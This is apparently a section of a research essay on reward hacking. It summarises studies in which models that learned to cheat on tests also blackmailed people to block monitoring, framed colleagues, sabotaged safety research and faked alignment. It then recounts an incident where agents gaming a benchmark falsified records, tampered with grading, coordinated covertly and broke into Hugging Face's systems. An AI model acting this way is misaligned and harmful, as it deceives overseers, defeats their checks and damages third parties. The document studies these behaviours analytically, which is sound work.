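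METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), which reduces the pressure to hide its intentions there. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less bad behaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. The belief that somebody is watching is therefore a third possible reason for a model not to tamper with its score, besides caring about the task and caring about its influence after release.

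### What a model learns from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour by training models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were, although the training tasks called for none of this.

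The most effective remedy tested was to say in the training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The models still cheated but did not become more broadly misaligned. A likely explanation is that models associate cheating with bad intentions, so learning to cheat also strengthens those intentions. Permission would weaken that association, so the models could learn to cheat without strengthening the bad intentions.

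Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. They gave the model hints about how to cheat and, in some runs, permission to do so. For comparison, they also used a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. They then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, including how often the model used or attempted blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own role.

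In runs where the model discovered cheating, it was cheating almost every time by the end. Its misalignment rose as the cheating began, with no such rise in runs where the model never discovered cheating. Models that cheated without permission ended with average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, while those that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

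Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model the same reassurance before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. After this training, the model's answers described reward hacking favorably and defended this view in debates. But when the model later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned in all four runs, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, than in any of the five ordinary runs. If the documents had no effect, the probability that these four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, or about 0.008.

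The effect of permitting cheating is less certain than the effect of cheating itself. Golechha and colleagues (2026) built similar environments and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment until something in the context triggers it, so a model that looks safe in the usual tests may still be misaligned.

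The cheating in Jose and Stastny's experiment took two forms. The model could write out the expected answers without solving the problem, which is reward hacking, or end the test program before it checked anything. Ending the program is better described as tampering, because it stops the process that is supposed to compute the reward. Neither form is wireheading, since the model never wrote its own score.

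These experiments can't show that a model prefers counterfeits to real success, because the tests were wrong and honest work would have received no reward. They are more informative about Turner's argument. Models with and without permission to cheat did much the same things for the same reward but learned different lessons, so what a model learns apparently depends partly on what it thinks it is doing when it is rewarded. If training simply turned reward into the model's goal, a sentence about whether cheating was acceptable should have made little difference.

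### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their work would be scored (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

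The test was ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness could not be used to get the flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

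Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without solving it. That would have been enough to pass, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also read the record of their work and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI wasn't using such a check. The agents nevertheless spent days trying to defeat one. They tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. At least 96 transcripts contained some false output, all of it from small and obvious trials. No agent found a general way to fool the scorer in the period under investigation.

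This search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

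Calculating the flag was reward hacking. The false records were attempted input tampering, as Everitt and colleagues use the term, since they would have deceived the scorer without changing it. The plans to interfere with the grading were attempts to tamper with the scoring process itself. Nothing in the incident was wireheading, because no agent set its own score, and scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running.

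It is less clear that the agents were reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to give the others information about the scorer, which makes little sense for an agent that wants only its own score. But these agents often had little to lose. Those that had already seen a flag they had not earned believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, and other agents used that argument to recruit them for experiments. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, had prepared a risky experiment on the scorer but removed it minutes before submitting. It estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of ruining its submission and would probably gain it little. The agents seem to have wanted to get high scores and to help one another, and neither motive led them to care whether a score was deserved.

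The incident is poor evidence for a drive to refuse counterfeit utility, at least in these models. Many of the agents understood that their tasks were impossible and that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of those tasks. These agents worked hard to produce a false record of having exploited the program in the intended way, which would have been worthless to an agent that wanted to actually do so.

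The agents could also recognize and resist fakes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, though Wijk and colleagues found one agent that apparently trusted a signature without checking it. This system resembles the internal police force that Omohundro expected AI systems to need, but the agents used it to protect their cooperation while many of them were trying to deceive the scorer.

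A few agents held back. One recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another joined but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, because it regarded this as manipulating a real person, and the other agent obeyed. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

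The agents that refused objected that the actions were harmful or outside their task. That is a good reason, but Omohundro predicted that agents would refuse because a false success is worthless to them. An agent with ethical limits might still accept a false pass that hurt no one.

The investigators studied only agents that had used the message board, and these had usually started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. Tens of thousands of other agents never appeared on the board. Some may have solved their tasks honestly or given up, but others may not have found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they refused to cheat.
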